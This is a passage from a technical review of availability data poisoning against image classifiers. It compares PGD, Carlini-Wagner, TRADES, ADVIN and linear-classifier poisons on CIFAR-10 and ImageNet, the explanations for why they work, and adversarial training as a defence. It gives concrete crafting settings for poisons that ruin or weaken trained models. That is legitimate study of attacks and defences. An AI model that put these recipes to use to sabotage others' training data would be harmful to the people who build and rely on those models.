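More attack steps can turn an ineffective poison into a strong one. The 20-step PGD poisons of Huang and colleagues failed. They differed from those of Fowl and colleagues in both the number of steps and the use of augmentation. Augmentation had little effect in the SignAdam test, which suggests that the number of steps is the more likely reason for the failure.

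In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly. They used Fowl and colleagues' code to craft class-targeted poisons for CIFAR-10 with 10, 100 and 250 steps, then trained ResNet-18 victims for 100 epochs. They also tried MI-FGSM, an attack that adds momentum by accumulating gradients from earlier steps.

They measured how well each attack transferred at test time by counting how often four separately trained networks misclassified the poisoned images. In the table, final accuracy is the victim's clean test accuracy after the last epoch, and peak accuracy is the highest it reached during training.

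| Attack | Steps | Crafting model | Test-time success on other networks | Final victim accuracy | Peak victim accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10 | ResNet-50 | 17.34% | 61.84% | 83.43% |
| PGD | 100 | ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 11.59% | 45.02% |
| PGD | 250 | ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 8.15% | 57.30% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | ResNet-18 | 33.63% | 25.27% | 71.18% |
| MI-FGSM | 100 | ResNet-18 | 41.46% | 14.58% | 69.05% |
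| MI-FGSM | 250 | ResNet-18 | 38.12% | 12.36% | 70.20% |

Going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowers the victim's final accuracy by 50 points. Both runs used the same type of crafting model, so the comparison is fairly clean. The further 3.4-point drop at 250 steps is harder to interpret because the crafting model also changed from a ResNet-50 to a ResNet-18. In the ablations by Fowl and colleagues, that change alone lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and going from 100 to 250 steps with a fixed crafting model lowered it by 3.6, so either could account for the whole drop.

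Together, the two papers suggest that PGD poisons become effective somewhere between 10 and 50 steps, which is consistent with the failure at 20 steps. Neither paper gives the step size. If it was small, the shorter runs may not have reached the perturbation limit, and part of the benefit of more steps may come from larger perturbations.

With cross-entropy, steps taken after the first misclassification may also make the image more likely to stay misclassified when it is cropped or shifted. A 250-step margin attack with $\kappa=0$ would get little of this benefit, and might have only as many useful steps as a much shorter cross-entropy attack.

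Test-time success still doesn't determine poisoning success. The 250-step MI-FGSM poisons fool the other networks on only 38% of images, but they reduce the victim's accuracy to 12.36%. Another attack in the study, which recolours the images, warps them slightly and adds a PGD perturbation, fools the other networks on 91% of images but leaves the victim with 80% accuracy. This result shows that a highly transferable attack can make a poor poison, but it isn't a fair comparison of losses because the attack makes different kinds of changes and isn't bound by the usual pixel limit.

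#### Peak accuracy gives a different ranking

Poisons crafted with 250 PGD steps leave the victim with lower final accuracy than those crafted with 100 steps, but higher peak accuracy. A victim trained on the 250-step poisons reaches 57.30% accuracy around epoch 8, then falls to 8.15%. Anyone with a clean validation set could save the model at its peak, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argue that peak accuracy is the better measure of a poison.

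The victim's peak accuracy was lower for poisons it learned quickly, as measured by the first epoch in which its training loss fell below 0.5. By this measure, it learned some simple random patterns faster than PGD poisons. A pattern of four coloured patches, shared by every image in a class, kept the victim's accuracy at or below 24.51% throughout training.

Fowl and colleagues report only final accuracy for their Carlini-Wagner poisons. Early stopping could considerably shrink the gap between the two objectives if a victim model learns useful features before the PGD poisons lower its accuracy. The gap could instead grow if victims of the Carlini-Wagner poisons also peak above their final accuracy.

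#### Results for the same method differ between research groups

The rerun by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also gives some idea of how reproducible these numbers are. Its result of 8.15% is within a percentage point of the 7.25% that Fowl and colleagues reported for class-targeted poisons, the matching case. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead compare it with 6.25%, the original result for untargeted poisons.

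A later test found a much weaker effect. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, report 20.28% for a ResNet-18 trained on poisons from the class-targeted method. Results for the loss-minimising poisons of Huang and colleagues vary even more:

| Poison | Original paper | Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-targeted PGD, 250 steps | 7.25% | 8.15% | 20.28% |
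| Loss-minimising, one perturbation per image | 19.93% | 32.83% | 10.16% |

PGD makes the stronger poison in the first two columns and the weaker one in the third. Differences in victim training may explain the reversal. For instance, Liu and colleagues start with a learning rate of 0.01, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues start with 0.1.

The gap between PGD and Carlini-Wagner on a ResNet-18 is about twice the largest disagreement in this table, so it is unlikely to come from victim training alone. Comparing numbers from separate papers could not reveal a smaller difference, such as the one we would expect between PGD and TRADES based on their gradients.

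### Other changes to the crafting loss

Huang and colleagues tried something close to the reverse of the Carlini-Wagner experiment. They kept cross-entropy as the loss and replaced PGD with a penalty on the size of the perturbation, which is the structure of the original Carlini-Wagner attack. Their poisons minimise the loss on the true label, so the problem for each image became

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\,\|\delta\|_2^2+\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta;\theta),y)$$

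with $c=1$ and 200 optimisation steps. The new poisons worked well but were slightly less effective than the PGD version. Huang and colleagues also let the crafting model train for longer between updates of the perturbations, so the optimiser wasn't the only change. They mention Carlini-Wagner as another possible way to make their poisons but don't test it.

If this result carries over to loss-maximising poisons, a poisoner would lose little by using a distance penalty instead of a fixed limit. It may not carry over, because reducing a loss that is already low takes only a small perturbation, while the original Carlini-Wagner attack has to move an image into another class and then shrinks the perturbation as far as it can.

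Liu and colleagues found a setting where the choice of loss determines whether crafting works. They work on the two-level problem directly, training a network that generates perturbations alongside a simulated victim. The attacker tries to raise the victim's loss on clean images, and because cross-entropy has no upper bound, the attacker can keep raising it indefinitely. In their experiments, the gradient became about 100 times larger than with their alternative loss and diverged. Even when they limited the size of the gradient, the victim's training loss did not settle.

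Their replacement can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}}=\log\min_{k\neq y}p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$ on a clean image. It rewards the attacker for raising the probability of the *least* likely wrong class. The best possible outcome is that the true class gets no probability and the wrong classes share it equally. With ten classes, each wrong class then has a probability of 1/9 and the loss reaches its maximum of about −2.2. With this bounded loss, training converged, and the resulting poisons left a ResNet-18 with 13.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

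PGD avoids the exploding gradient because its steps use only the gradient's sign, so the finding doesn't imply that cross-entropy is a poor choice for ordinary PGD poisons. Liu and colleagues report that the optimisation failed to converge with cross-entropy, but they don't report the victim accuracy.

Liu and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner margin in their theory. A classifier is correct when its margin is negative, so a loss based only on the sign of the margin counts correct answers exactly. They prove that an attacker who solved the two-level problem with that loss would drive the victim's accuracy as low as possible. This gives the margin a theoretical advantage over cross-entropy, which can be high even when most answers are correct. But the proof concerns the victim's margin on clean images, whereas Fowl and colleagues maximise the margin of a different network on perturbed images,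 so the advantage doesn't carry over to their experiment.

Some newer methods design their losses specifically for poisoning. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, who also attribute the failure of early PGD poisons to using 20 steps, craft perturbations with a simple linear classifier in less than one GPU minute. Their loss combines two goals:

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f(\delta),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta),\text{uniform}\big)$$

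Here $f$ is the linear classifier. The first term makes $f$ predict the true label from the perturbation alone, and the second pushes its prediction on the released image, $x-\delta$, toward a uniform distribution. A ResNet-18 trained on the released images reaches 12.77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the method generally performs well for any $\lambda$ between 0.3 and 0.9. Here too the balance between a cross-entropy term and a KL term seems to matter little, though the KL term in TRADES does not use a uniform distribution.

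### The missing test of TRADES

The literature appears to contain no direct comparison of poisons crafted with PGD, TRADES and Carlini-Wagner. Poisoning research has used TRADES in other roles. Liu, Wang and Gao use it to train the simulated victim in their adversarial experiments. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poisons made using crafting models trained with TRADES, which changes those models' weights but not the loss that PGD maximises.

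The prediction that PGD and TRADES poisons should be similar is therefore based only on the gradients. The Carlini-Wagner result isn't evidence against it, because the KL objective has no cap that could stop the attack early.

Testing whether the objective matters would not take much computing. According to Fowl and colleagues, crafting a CIFAR-10 poison typically takes about six hours on four graphics cards, including training the crafting model. With an existing crafting model and a single restart, it takes about 45 minutes. An experimenter could compare cross-entropy, KL, and the margin objective with $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=50$, using five random starts for each. Those 20 poisoned datasets would take about 15 hours to craft, plus the time to train the victim models. The repeated starts would show whether the difference between two objectives is larger than the variation between starts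 with the same objective.

In a class-targeted version of the experiment, every attack would push a given class towards the same wrong class. This would help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the target classes. The experiment could include cross-entropy and the margin objective but not TRADES, which has no separate targeted form.

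## What poisoned models learn

The accuracy of ResNet-18 victims trained on PGD poisons differed by 42 percentage points from that of victims trained on Carlini-Wagner poisons, although both kinds of perturbation are designed to make the crafting model misclassify an image. Tests on the victim models give some idea of what lowers their accuracy.

Fowl and colleagues first checked whether their victim models had learned the PGD poisons, since some earlier poisoning methods try to stall training. The ResNet-18 victims classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images correctly, and the other four architectures did about as well. But on the clean originals of the same images, the ResNet-18 victims scored 6.16%, VGG19 scored 10.98%, and the other three scored between 6% and 7%.

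These scores almost equal the victims' accuracy on unseen test images, which is 6.25% for ResNet-18. A poisoned victim fails on its own training images once the perturbation is removed, whereas an ordinary overfitted model still does well on the images it trained on. For the victim, the clean image is the adversarial example, because it differs by at most 8/255 per pixel from an image that the victim classifies correctly.

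What a model learns from poisoned images may fail to carry over to clean ones partly because the poisoned images are so unnatural, but the content of the perturbation must matter too. Random noise within the same limit also makes images unnatural, yet it lowers the victim's accuracy by only about four points.

### Features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues favour an explanation from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that networks rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images but that a small perturbation can change. The outline of a dog is a robust feature because a small perturbation cannot erase it. A perturbation that makes a network classify the dog as a cat adds non-robust cat features without changing the outline.

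Suppose a poisoner perturbs every dog picture towards "cat" and keeps the label "dog". Each picture now contains a visible dog and faint cat features. The victim model can reduce its training loss by associating the label "dog" with dog shapes, faint cat features, or both. If it relies mainly on the cat features, it will fit the training set perfectly but label clean pictures of cats as dogs at test time, because they contain those features too.

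How the victim model labels clean dog pictures depends on the rest of the poisoned dataset. If the poisoner perturbed bird pictures towards "dog", the model learns to associate faint dog features with the label "bird", so it labels clean dogs as birds.

This account holds only if the victim relies more on the faint features than on the visible animal. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks learn non-robust features in standard training, even when robust features also predict the label. The poisoned victims' low accuracy suggests that the faint features usually determine the prediction when the two conflict.

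The account also predicts which mistakes the victim will make. Fowl and colleagues tested this with class-targeted poisons, perturbing the images in each CIFAR-10 class towards the class three places along in the dataset's list. Cats were perturbed towards frogs, for example, and frogs towards trucks. The victims confused the same pairs in reverse, such as by classifying frogs as cats, although they were new networks with no access to the crafting model.

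### The relabelling test

If the perturbations contain useful features with the wrong labels, changing the labels to match those features should make the poisons useful for training. Fowl and colleagues relabeled each poisoned image with the class the crafting model predicted for it, so a dog image that the model classified as a cat got the label "cat". They tried one-hot labels and softmax labels, which give the crafting model's probability for every class. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

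| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, original labels | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Poisons, one-hot relabelling | 74.95% | 78.98% | 77.72% | 78.55% | 74.33% |
| Poisons, softmax relabelling | 75.88% | 75.69% | 73.57% | 70.26% | 69.46% |
| SVHN images, one-hot relabelling | 31.13% | 30.19% | 40.71% | 40.31% | 34.18% |

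A ResNet-18 trained on images that look mislabelled to humans reaches 78.98% accuracy with one-hot labels and 75.69% with softmax labels. Training on clean data gives 94.56%, so the perturbations don't provide all the information that clean data does. Part of the gap is probably because the visible animals are paired with the wrong labels.

The last row is a control. A trained network's labels contain some information about its decision boundaries, and a new network might learn from that information even if the images had no useful features. So Fowl and colleagues had the CIFAR-10 crafting model label SVHN images of house numbers, then trained victims on the result. Their accuracy was far below that of victims trained on the relabelled poisons but well above the 10% expected from guessing, so victims can learn something from the labels alone. The control may underestimate this effect. House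 numbers look very unlike animals and vehicles, so the crafting model's labels for them may contain less information about its decision boundaries than its labels for CIFAR-10 pictures would.

Another experiment is harder to explain by leaked boundaries alone. Fowl and colleagues relabelled their class-targeted poisons and deleted every picture of a cat. The only training images labelled "cat" were aeroplanes perturbed towards that class, yet the victim could recognise clean cats. It also tended to classify clean frogs as trucks, because the training set contained frog pictures perturbed towards "truck" and labelled "truck". So the victim learned from the visible frogs as well as from the perturbations.

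Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the relabelling test, also found that architectures more easily fooled by adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 learned more from a relabelled dataset made with that ResNet-50. This suggests that different networks use similar non-robust features, which would help explain why poisons crafted on one architecture work on others.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) also reports wrong-class features in the perturbations generated during adversarial training. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) repeated the relabelling test with many source networks and found that the results varied with how many epochs each source had trained. Adversarial examples can therefore differ in how much useful wrong-class content they carry, which a test-time success rate does not measure.

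### The choice of target class

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the choice of wrong class matters more than the perturbation limit. The table gives the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 victims in Fowl and colleagues' experiments. A victim trained on clean images reaches 66.56%.

| Perturbation limit | Untargeted PGD | Class-targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 45.07% | 3.57% |
| 8/255 | 36.63% | 1.45% |

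Doubling the limit strengthens the untargeted poisons by about 8 points, while choosing the target classes at the smaller limit strengthens them by more than 41.

One possible reason is that untargeted attacks on ImageNet tend to push images into relatively few classes. If an attack used only 20 of the 1,000 classes as targets, an average of 50 original classes would share each target. A victim model that detected the added features could then only narrow the label down to about 50 candidates, and would have to learn useful features from the image itself to do better. A class-targeted attack gives each class its own target, so the added features identify the label exactly. Fowl and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, but did not test it by varying the number of target classes.

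The results on CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis reasonably well. With only ten classes, untargeted poisons are about as strong as class-targeted ones at 8/255. At 4/255, class-targeted poisons are stronger, reducing a ResNet-18 victim's accuracy to 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for untargeted ones. A consistent target may help most when the perturbations are weak or there are many classes.

Target classes may also explain why some untargeted poisons fail. Fowl and colleagues suspect that PGD's random start influences which wrong class an image moves towards. Two runs could then reach similar losses on the crafting model but assign the images to different classes, and one assignment could make a much better poison. Class-targeted poisons avoid this variation, and Fowl and colleagues recommend them as stronger and more stable.

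### Poisons as shortcuts

*Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler explanation, that poisons work because the perturbations are extremely easy to learn, whether or not they resemble another class. On this view, the perturbations are shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the label during training but not in later use, such as a grass background in pictures of cows.

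To test this, they trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, labelling each with the class of its original image. The classifier fitted 91.5% of untargeted PGD perturbations and 100% of class-targeted ones, compared with 49.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

They then made perturbations unrelated to the features of any real class. They drew random points in ten well-separated clusters, one per class, enlarged each coordinate into an 8×8-pixel patch, and added the faint patterns to the images. A ResNet-18 trained on the result reached only 13.54% accuracy on clean images. Generating the patterns took less than three seconds, compared with more than an hour for PGD poisons. Availability poisoning therefore does not always require wrong-class features, though PGD poisons may still depend on them.

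Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, extended the argument from perturbations to whole poisoned images. They found that simple networks fit poisoned images much better than clean ones, and concluded that this is why poisons work.

Two other papers dispute the role of linear separability, or how well a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) found a counterexample in autoregressive poisons, which add patterns generated from neighbouring pixels by a simple rule. A linear classifier fits only 39.58% of these perturbations, a smaller share than it fits of clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisons reaches a test accuracy of only 13.77%.

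*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine poisoning methods and found almost no relation between linear separability and strength. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical ordering, was 0.03 for the perturbations and 0.28 for the poisoned images.

The four papers report these linear fits for CIFAR-10:

| Paper | Clean images | PGD perturbations alone | PGD-poisoned images |
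|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 49.9% | 91.5% untargeted, 100% class-targeted | – |
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 53.88% | 100% class-targeted | – |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2023 | 46.53% | – | 82.48% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | 47.99% | 86.53% | 56.96% |

The perturbations alone were easy to fit in all three papers that tested them. The results for whole images conflict, possibly because the papers used different versions of the PGD poisons. The victim model trains only on whole images, so the last column is more relevant to what it could learn.

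Zhu, Miao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. They estimated it between a victim model's internal features for clean images and for their poisoned versions. The estimate fell from 0.71 for clean data to 0.59 for PGD poisons, and methods that lowered it more tended to produce stronger poisons (rank correlation 0.78). But lower mutual information is compatible with both accounts, because a victim that fits the poisons and fails on the clean images must process the two differently, whether it has learned cat features or a meaningless pattern.

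### Evidence that separates the two accounts

The wrong-class and shortcut accounts predict different errors on clean images. If the perturbations were only a meaningless shortcut, a victim model tested without them should be reduced to guessing, and guesses unrelated to the true class score 10% on CIFAR-10's balanced test set. Most victims of PGD poisons score 6% or 7%, and their errors follow the crafting targets, so they must be responding to real features in the clean images and attaching the wrong label to them.

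Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found further evidence by replacing the last layer of poisoned networks. They froze the other layers, which turn an image into features, and trained a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99% with features from a victim of class-targeted PGD poisons, compared with 39.56% for a victim of loss-minimising poisons and 35.97% for an untrained network. The PGD victim's features also became more useful as training on the poisons continued. A network that had learned real features but tied them to the wrong labels would produce both results. Victims of random class-wide noise also yielded useful features, with accuracy up to 66.79%, but only early in training, before the noise had corrupted them.

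Shallow networks are another test, since they should be able to exploit a very simple shortcut. In 2026 experiments by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, a two-layer network reached 55.78% accuracy after training on PGD poisons, almost the same as its 56.15% on clean data. Loss-minimising poisons reduced its accuracy to 32.50%. The PGD poisons did severe damage only to convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which suggests that only more capable architectures learn their features. This may not hold for every set of PGD poisons, given the disagreement over how easily simple networks fit them.

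Removing colour also weakens some poisons much more than others. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues trained victims with greyscale conversion as an augmentation. Accuracy rose from about 25% to 89% for loss-minimising poisons and from 24% to 83% for the synthetic patterns of Yu and colleagues. It stayed at 19% for class-targeted PGD poisons, so victims of those poisons aren't learning a simple colour code.

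Some results favour the shortcut account. Zhu, Miao and colleagues poisoned only the aeroplane class and left the other nine clean. Victim models trained on the PGD version correctly classified 0.2% of clean aeroplane images and 95.3% of images from the other classes. No other class had images perturbed towards "aeroplane", so the models could not have learned to attach aeroplane features to a different label. They more likely learned to identify aeroplanes by the perturbation, and assigned aeroplane images without it to other classes.

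Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tried to remove shortcuts directly. They trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, deleted the ten directions in pixel space that it used, and trained a new victim model on what remained. This raised accuracy from 10.03% to 90.37% for random class-wide noise, but only from 7.96% to 14.74% for PGD poisons. The small gain for PGD poisons doesn't rule out a linear shortcut, because the classifier was trained on the perturbations mixed with the images and may not have found the right directions.

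Liu and colleagues argue that poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They poisoned half of the training set and attacked the resulting models with FGSM, which works best when a network is locally linear. At a limit of 1/255, FGSM reduced accuracy by 25 points more when the training set included class-targeted PGD poisons than when it contained only the clean half, the largest difference among eight methods. However, a network that relies on non-robust features should also be easy to attack, so this test can't distinguish linearity from the wrong-class account.

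Both explanations can be partly right. A PGD perturbation can act as a shortcut because it predicts the training label, and its wrong-class features can determine which mistakes the victim model makes on clean images. If so, a strong poison would need features that are easier for the model to use than the visible object and that identify the label consistently across a class.

### Possible reasons for weak Carlini-Wagner poisons

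Carlini-Wagner perturbations could fall short on either requirement. If the attack used $\kappa=0$, it may have stopped before adding enough cat features to compete with the visible dog. There might also have been too few target classes, or the images of one class might have been spread too widely among them.

Both explanations are untested. Fowl and colleagues report no results for relabelled Carlini-Wagner poisons, so training a ResNet-18 on them would be an easy first step. If it reached about 79%, as it does with relabelled PGD poisons, a shortage of wrong-class features would be an unlikely cause, and the next thing to check would be the distribution of target classes. A much lower score would suggest that the attack had added too few of those features.

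## Poisons and adversarially trained models

Most of the victim models discussed so far were trained on the poisoned images with standard training. The victim can also be adversarially trained, and so can the model used to craft the poisons. Most poisoning papers that mention TRADES use it to train one of these two models and leave the loss that generates the perturbations unchanged.

Training the crafting model with TRADES is a much bigger change than maximising the KL objective, because it changes the model's weights and the features that a perturbation must contain to alter the predictions. So poisons from a TRADES-trained model can differ greatly from ordinary PGD poisons, even when both come from PGD with cross-entropy.

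### Crafting models trained with TRADES

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* tests TRADES on both sides, in the crafting model and in the victim. The paper's method, ADVIN, makes poisons for victims that use adversarial training. It starts with a randomly initialised ResNet-18 and alternates between two steps:

1. Targeted PGD moves each image towards the next class in the dataset's list, with 60 steps of 2/255 and a perturbation limit of 32/255.
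2. The crafting model trains adversarially for 30 steps on the perturbed images, labelled with those wrong classes.

The loop ends when the crafting model assigns at least 99% of the poisons to their target classes, usually within five rounds. The poisoner then releases the images with their original labels.

An appendix varies the training method for the crafting model and the victim among Mądry's original adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. All the poisons use targeted cross-entropy. Each cell in the table gives the victim's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, then its accuracy under 20-step PGD with a limit of 8/255.

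| Crafting model's training | Mądry victim | MART victim | TRADES victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 85.14% / 51.71% | 81.78% / 55.56% | 82.44% / 55.12% |
| Mądry | 56.52% / 0.57% | 56.40% / 0.68% | 56.51% / 1.66% |
| MART | 52.83% / 7.05% | 50.20% / 7.54% | 53.44% / 11.73% |
| TRADES | 44.87% / 1.49% | 41.99% / 1.61% | 46.18% / 3.90% |

Poisons crafted with a TRADES-trained model lower clean accuracy by 10 to 14 points more than poisons crafted with a model trained by Mądry's method, the default. The victim's training method matters less, changing clean accuracy by at most about 4 points for a given crafting method. Crafting with the victim's own training method doesn't help the poisoner, since TRADES victims keep slightly more accuracy on TRADES-crafted poisons than other victims do.

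Measured by accuracy under attack, the default crafting method is slightly more effective than TRADES, and MART is the least effective of the three. A poisoner who wants a useless classifier would therefore choose TRADES, while one who only wants a classifier that is vulnerable to attack would have little reason to switch from the default.

The 10-to-14-point advantage may not come from the features that TRADES-trained models learn. The appendix gives one result per combination, without error bars, and other small changes to ADVIN have effects of similar size. Ending the loop at 90% instead of 99% raises the default victim's clean accuracy from 56.52% to 64.21%. Confining the perturbation to a 16-by-16 patch, a quarter of the image, lowers it to 44.16%. If the TRADES-trained model needed a different number of rounds to reach 99%, that alone could have made its poisons stronger or weaker.

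### Why another robust crafting model failed

Fowl and colleagues also tried an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the crafting model and concluded that such models make ineffective poisons. Their ResNet-18 victim kept 81.79% accuracy, and the other four architectures kept between 77.70% and 85.58%. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Fowl and colleagues | ADVIN, default version |
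|---|---|---|
| Crafting model | Adversarially trained, then frozen | Trained adversarially on the poisons, with the wrong labels |
| Perturbation limit | 8/255 | 32/255 |
| Direction of the attack | Apparently untargeted, as in the paper's other ablations | Each class towards the next |
| Victim's training | Standard | Adversarial, with a limit of 8/255 |
| ResNet-18 victim on clean data | 94.56% | 85.14% |
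| ResNet-18 victim on poisons | 81.79% | 56.52% |

The victim's training doesn't explain the disagreement. A ResNet-18 with standard training on ADVIN poisons reaches only 13.12% accuracy, so a robust crafting model can make strong poisons for standard victims too.

The perturbation limit is a more likely cause. In the ADVIN study, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on clean data classified about 70% of its training images correctly under attack with a limit of 8/255. If Fowl and colleagues' crafting model was similarly robust, PGD would have failed to change its prediction on most images, and those images would contain few features of a wrong class. ADVIN's limit for its poisons is four times as large.

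The choice of target classes also matters. In another ADVIN experiment, the poisons came from a frozen robust model with a limit of 32/255, and the victims trained adversarially. Perturbing each class toward the next, or swapping classes in pairs, reduced the victim's accuracy under attack from about 50% to between 30% and 35%. Random targets, the least likely class and the most easily confused class all failed. An untargeted attack probably behaves most like targeting the most easily confused class, because it tends to push an image into the nearest wrong class.

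However, a large perturbation limit isn't enough to poison adversarially trained victims. With consistent targets and a limit of 32/255, poisons from a frozen *standard* model were almost useless against them. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* explains that a standard model's perturbations consist mostly of what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, which adversarial training teaches the victim to ignore.

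### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training was by far the most effective of the defences that Fowl and colleagues tested on their class-targeted poisons. A ResNet-18 victim trained this way reached 83.01% accuracy. The next best defence, clipping the training gradients and adding noise to them, reached 24.61%. Smoothing the images, adding random noise and mixing images together all left the victim below 16%.

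The remaining gap to 94.56%, the accuracy of standard training on clean data, comes mostly from the defence, because adversarial training reaches only about 82% to 85% on CIFAR-10 even without poison. The drop is larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean data from 76.13% to 47.91%.

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that adversarial training limits the damage from any poison within the victim's own perturbation limit. For a single image, the argument takes one line. Suppose the poisoner changes $x$ to $x+\delta$, with $\|\delta\|\le\epsilon$. During adversarial training, the victim looks for the worst change $r$ to the poisoned image within the same limit. One allowed choice is $r=-\delta$, which restores the clean image, so

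$$\mathcal{L}(F(x;\theta),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta+r;\theta),y)$$

Averaged over all images, the victim's loss on clean data cannot exceed its adversarial loss on poisoned data. Adversarial training on the poisoned data minimises that adversarial loss, and so limits the loss on clean data.

The inequality holds for every $\delta$ within the limit, so it doesn't matter whether the poisoner used cross-entropy, KL or the margin objective. But the inequality only helps if the victim can achieve a low adversarial loss on new images as well as the training set. PGD also only approximates the maximum on the right-hand side, so the loss the victim measures may be lower than the true bound.

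Experiments by Tao and colleagues agree with the theorem. They trained ResNet-18 victims on two kinds of CIFAR-10 poison, both with perturbations limited to 8/255. One kind was class-targeted, and the other minimised a frozen standard model's loss on the true label, which made that model more confident in the right answer.

| Victim's training | Clean data | Class-targeted poisons | Loss-minimising poisons |
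|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.62% | 15.70% | 61.35% |
| On images with random noise | 94.26% | 17.32% | 63.36% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 85.18% | 84.18% | 86.74% |

The choice of objective makes a difference of 46 points for a standard victim. With adversarial training, the difference is less than 3 points, and a victim trained on the loss-minimising poisons is slightly more accurate than one trained on clean data.

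#### When the victim's limit is too small

The guarantee no longer holds if the poisoner's limit is larger than the victim's, as in ADVIN. The next table gives clean test accuracy for victims that train with different limits. It includes January 2026 results for perturbation-induced linearization, Liu and colleagues' method for crafting poisons with a linear classifier.

| Victim's limit | Clean data (ADVIN study) | ADVIN poisons | Clean data (Liu and colleagues) | Linear-classifier poisons |
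|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.62% | 18.05% | 88.31% | 78.15% |
| 4/255 | 90.17% | 22.16% | 86.41% | 83.36% |
| 8/255 | 85.14% | 56.52% | 80.59% | 79.25% |
| 16/255 | 67.94% | 67.36% | 60.15% | 58.23% |
| 32/255 | 34.50% | 32.53% | – | – |

ADVIN poisons do almost no harm once the victim's limit reaches 16/255, half the poisoner's, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not always necessary. However, training with such a large limit lowers accuracy. The best of these victims reaches 67.36% when trained on ADVIN data, about 27 points below standard training on clean images.

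Victims of the linear-classifier poisons do much better. Adversarial training with a limit of 4/255 brings them to 83.36% accuracy, compared with 12.77% under standard training. Liu and colleagues still consider this a practical victory, because adversarial training takes far more computing than their poison does and the victim doesn't recover its full accuracy.

### Poisons that make robust models fragile

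The theorem bounds the loss on clean images only. A victim may have chosen adversarial training to protect against test-time attacks, and *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that a poison can undermine that protection while clean accuracy goes up.

The poison minimises the loss on the true label, as in the 2021 experiments, but the crafting model is slightly robust because it trains adversarially for ten epochs with a perturbation limit of 2/255. PGD then takes 100 steps within a limit of 8/255 to craft the poison. The strongest version also averages over random augmentations during crafting. A ResNet-18 trained adversarially on the poisoned data, with a limit of 8/255, reaches 87.60% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 82.17% for one trained the same way on clean data. Under AutoAttack, the model trained on poisoned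 data reaches 32.79%, compared with 46.99% for the one trained on clean data.

#### Why minimising the loss works

Tao and colleagues explain the result with a two-class model. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each input has one strong feature and many weak ones:

$$x_1\sim\mathcal{N}(y,\sigma^2),\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\sigma^2)$$

Each weak feature correlates only slightly with the label because $\eta$ is small, but together they help a classifier considerably. An attack can also reverse them easily. If $\eta=0.01$, an attack with a limit of 0.02 can move the average weak feature of a positive example from 0.01 to −0.01, which indicates the wrong label. A robust classifier should therefore rely on $x_1$ alone.

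If a poisoner with a limit of 0.02 maximises the loss, the average weak feature of a positive example moves to −0.01. During adversarial training, the victim's attack can move that feature by another 0.02 in either direction, so it no longer reliably indicates the label. The best linear classifier therefore ignores the weak features, which makes it robust.

If the poisoner minimises the loss instead, the average weak feature moves to 0.03. The victim's attack can only pull it down to 0.01, where it still predicts the correct label, so the victim learns to use it. On clean test images the average is back at 0.01, so clean accuracy benefits. A test-time attack can then push it to −0.01, which makes the classifier fail.

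In this model, the victim needs a training limit of $\epsilon+\eta$, here 0.03, before it stops using the weak features. For any data and any poison, $2\epsilon$ is enough, because every image within $\epsilon$ of the clean image is within $2\epsilon$ of the poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 14/255 brought accuracy back to 48.63% under AutoAttack and 80.00% on clean images. Victims trained with TRADES did about as well at 12/255, with 47.83% under AutoAttack and 79.63% on clean images.

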